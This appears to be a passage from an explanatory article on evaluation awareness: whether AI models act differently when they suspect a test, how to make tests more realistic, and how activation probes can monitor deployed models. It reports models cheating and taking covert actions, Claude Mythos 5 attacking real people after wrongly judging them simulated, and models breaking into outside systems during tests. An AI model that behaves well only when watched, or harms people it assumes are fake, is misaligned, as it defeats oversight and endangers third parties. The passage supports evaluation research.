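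| Benchmark line added, Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating | 57% | 53% |
| Test awareness removed from reasoning | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Test awareness added to reasoning | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |

All four comparisons suggest that models behave better when they take the situation to be a test, although the change for Fable 5.1 is small. peralice calls the Fable results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. The 34% also doesn't measure how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use, because the task was artificial even without the extra line.

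OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

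This may also explain the Fable 5.2 result. The added line mentioned a benchmark and described it as measuring behaviour, which is a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose. Testing a line that mentioned only a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

Experiments on open models have mostly found weaker or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed the answers of open reasoning models only slightly, if at all. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave models the same tasks framed as a test, as real use or neutrally. Only one model family, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused more often under the test framing than under the real-use framing, and the version of that model before instruction training refused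 more often under the real-use framing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found only weak relationships between detecting a test, behaving differently during a test and being controllable. Only one of the 15 correlations between its experiments was significant.

A high rate of suspicion that inputs are tests doesn't establish that a test result is wrong, and a model's score for detecting tests can't be used to correct the result. Researchers have to measure how suspicion affects the specific behaviour in the model they are studying.

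A model can also be wrong to suspect that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that misbehaves when it believes a situation is simulated will cause real harm if it is mistaken.

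### Making tests more like real use

The most direct remedy is to make test inputs harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's transcripts were often unrealistic, for example because they included suspiciously convenient tools. The team therefore copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and used summaries of AISI's real tasks as test material.

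On these ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use. Given one transcript of each, most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But all the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. Better simulation removes suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking file, but some suspicion comes from the task itself, because few real users ask a model to do work that would let it undermine an AI company's safety research.

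Souly and colleagues point out that a model's suspicion of being tested is less of a problem if the task that causes it would also cause it in real use. A model that treats any sensitive research task as a possible test will do so in both settings, so the test remains representative. This reasoning holds only if the model will be given such tasks after release.

Selecting for realism also risks hiding a model's suspicion instead of preventing it. If the model mentions a test, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, but the model may still suspect a test without the evaluator being able to see it. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models.

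In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having a new model write a replacement. This is close to a passive method, because nearly all of the input is natural. The new reply never reaches the user, so developers can run the test before releasing the model.

A replayed conversation can still seem like a test, because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. When they replaced up to nine of the last messages instead of one, this share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which a company can do if it has earlier models in use. Replay is harder for agents, because once the new model takes a different action, the recorded results no longer apply and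 the later ones have to be simulated.

Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been trained to behave differently in tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested had improved the model's results, but weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, because an internal intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce.

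### Reading activations in real use

A probe that runs while a model serves real users avoids the problem of artificial prompts altogether. The users' requests are real and the probe leaves the computation unchanged, so whatever the model does is its ordinary behaviour. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to wait. If a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

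$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}.$$

This reaches 95% when $pn$ is about 3. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would therefore require about three million conversations, and the harm may be done by the time the first case appears. A constructed test can present the relevant situation a thousand times in an afternoon.

Searching for rare events also produces many false alarms. A probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag about 3,000 of them in those three million, and at most three real cases. A person or another model then has to check the flagged conversations.

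Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The search examined text from tests and training rather than activations from customers' conversations. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

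Passive recording can't show how a model handles a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as its first chance to sabotage important research, so developers still need constructed tests. Passive readings can help check those tests. An analyst could run the same awareness probe on test inputs and on similar real traffic. If the scores differ clearly, the model's activations distinguish the two, even if the model never writes this down. If the scores are similar, the test is more credible, though the probe may have missed a difference.

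This check requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that without such access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.
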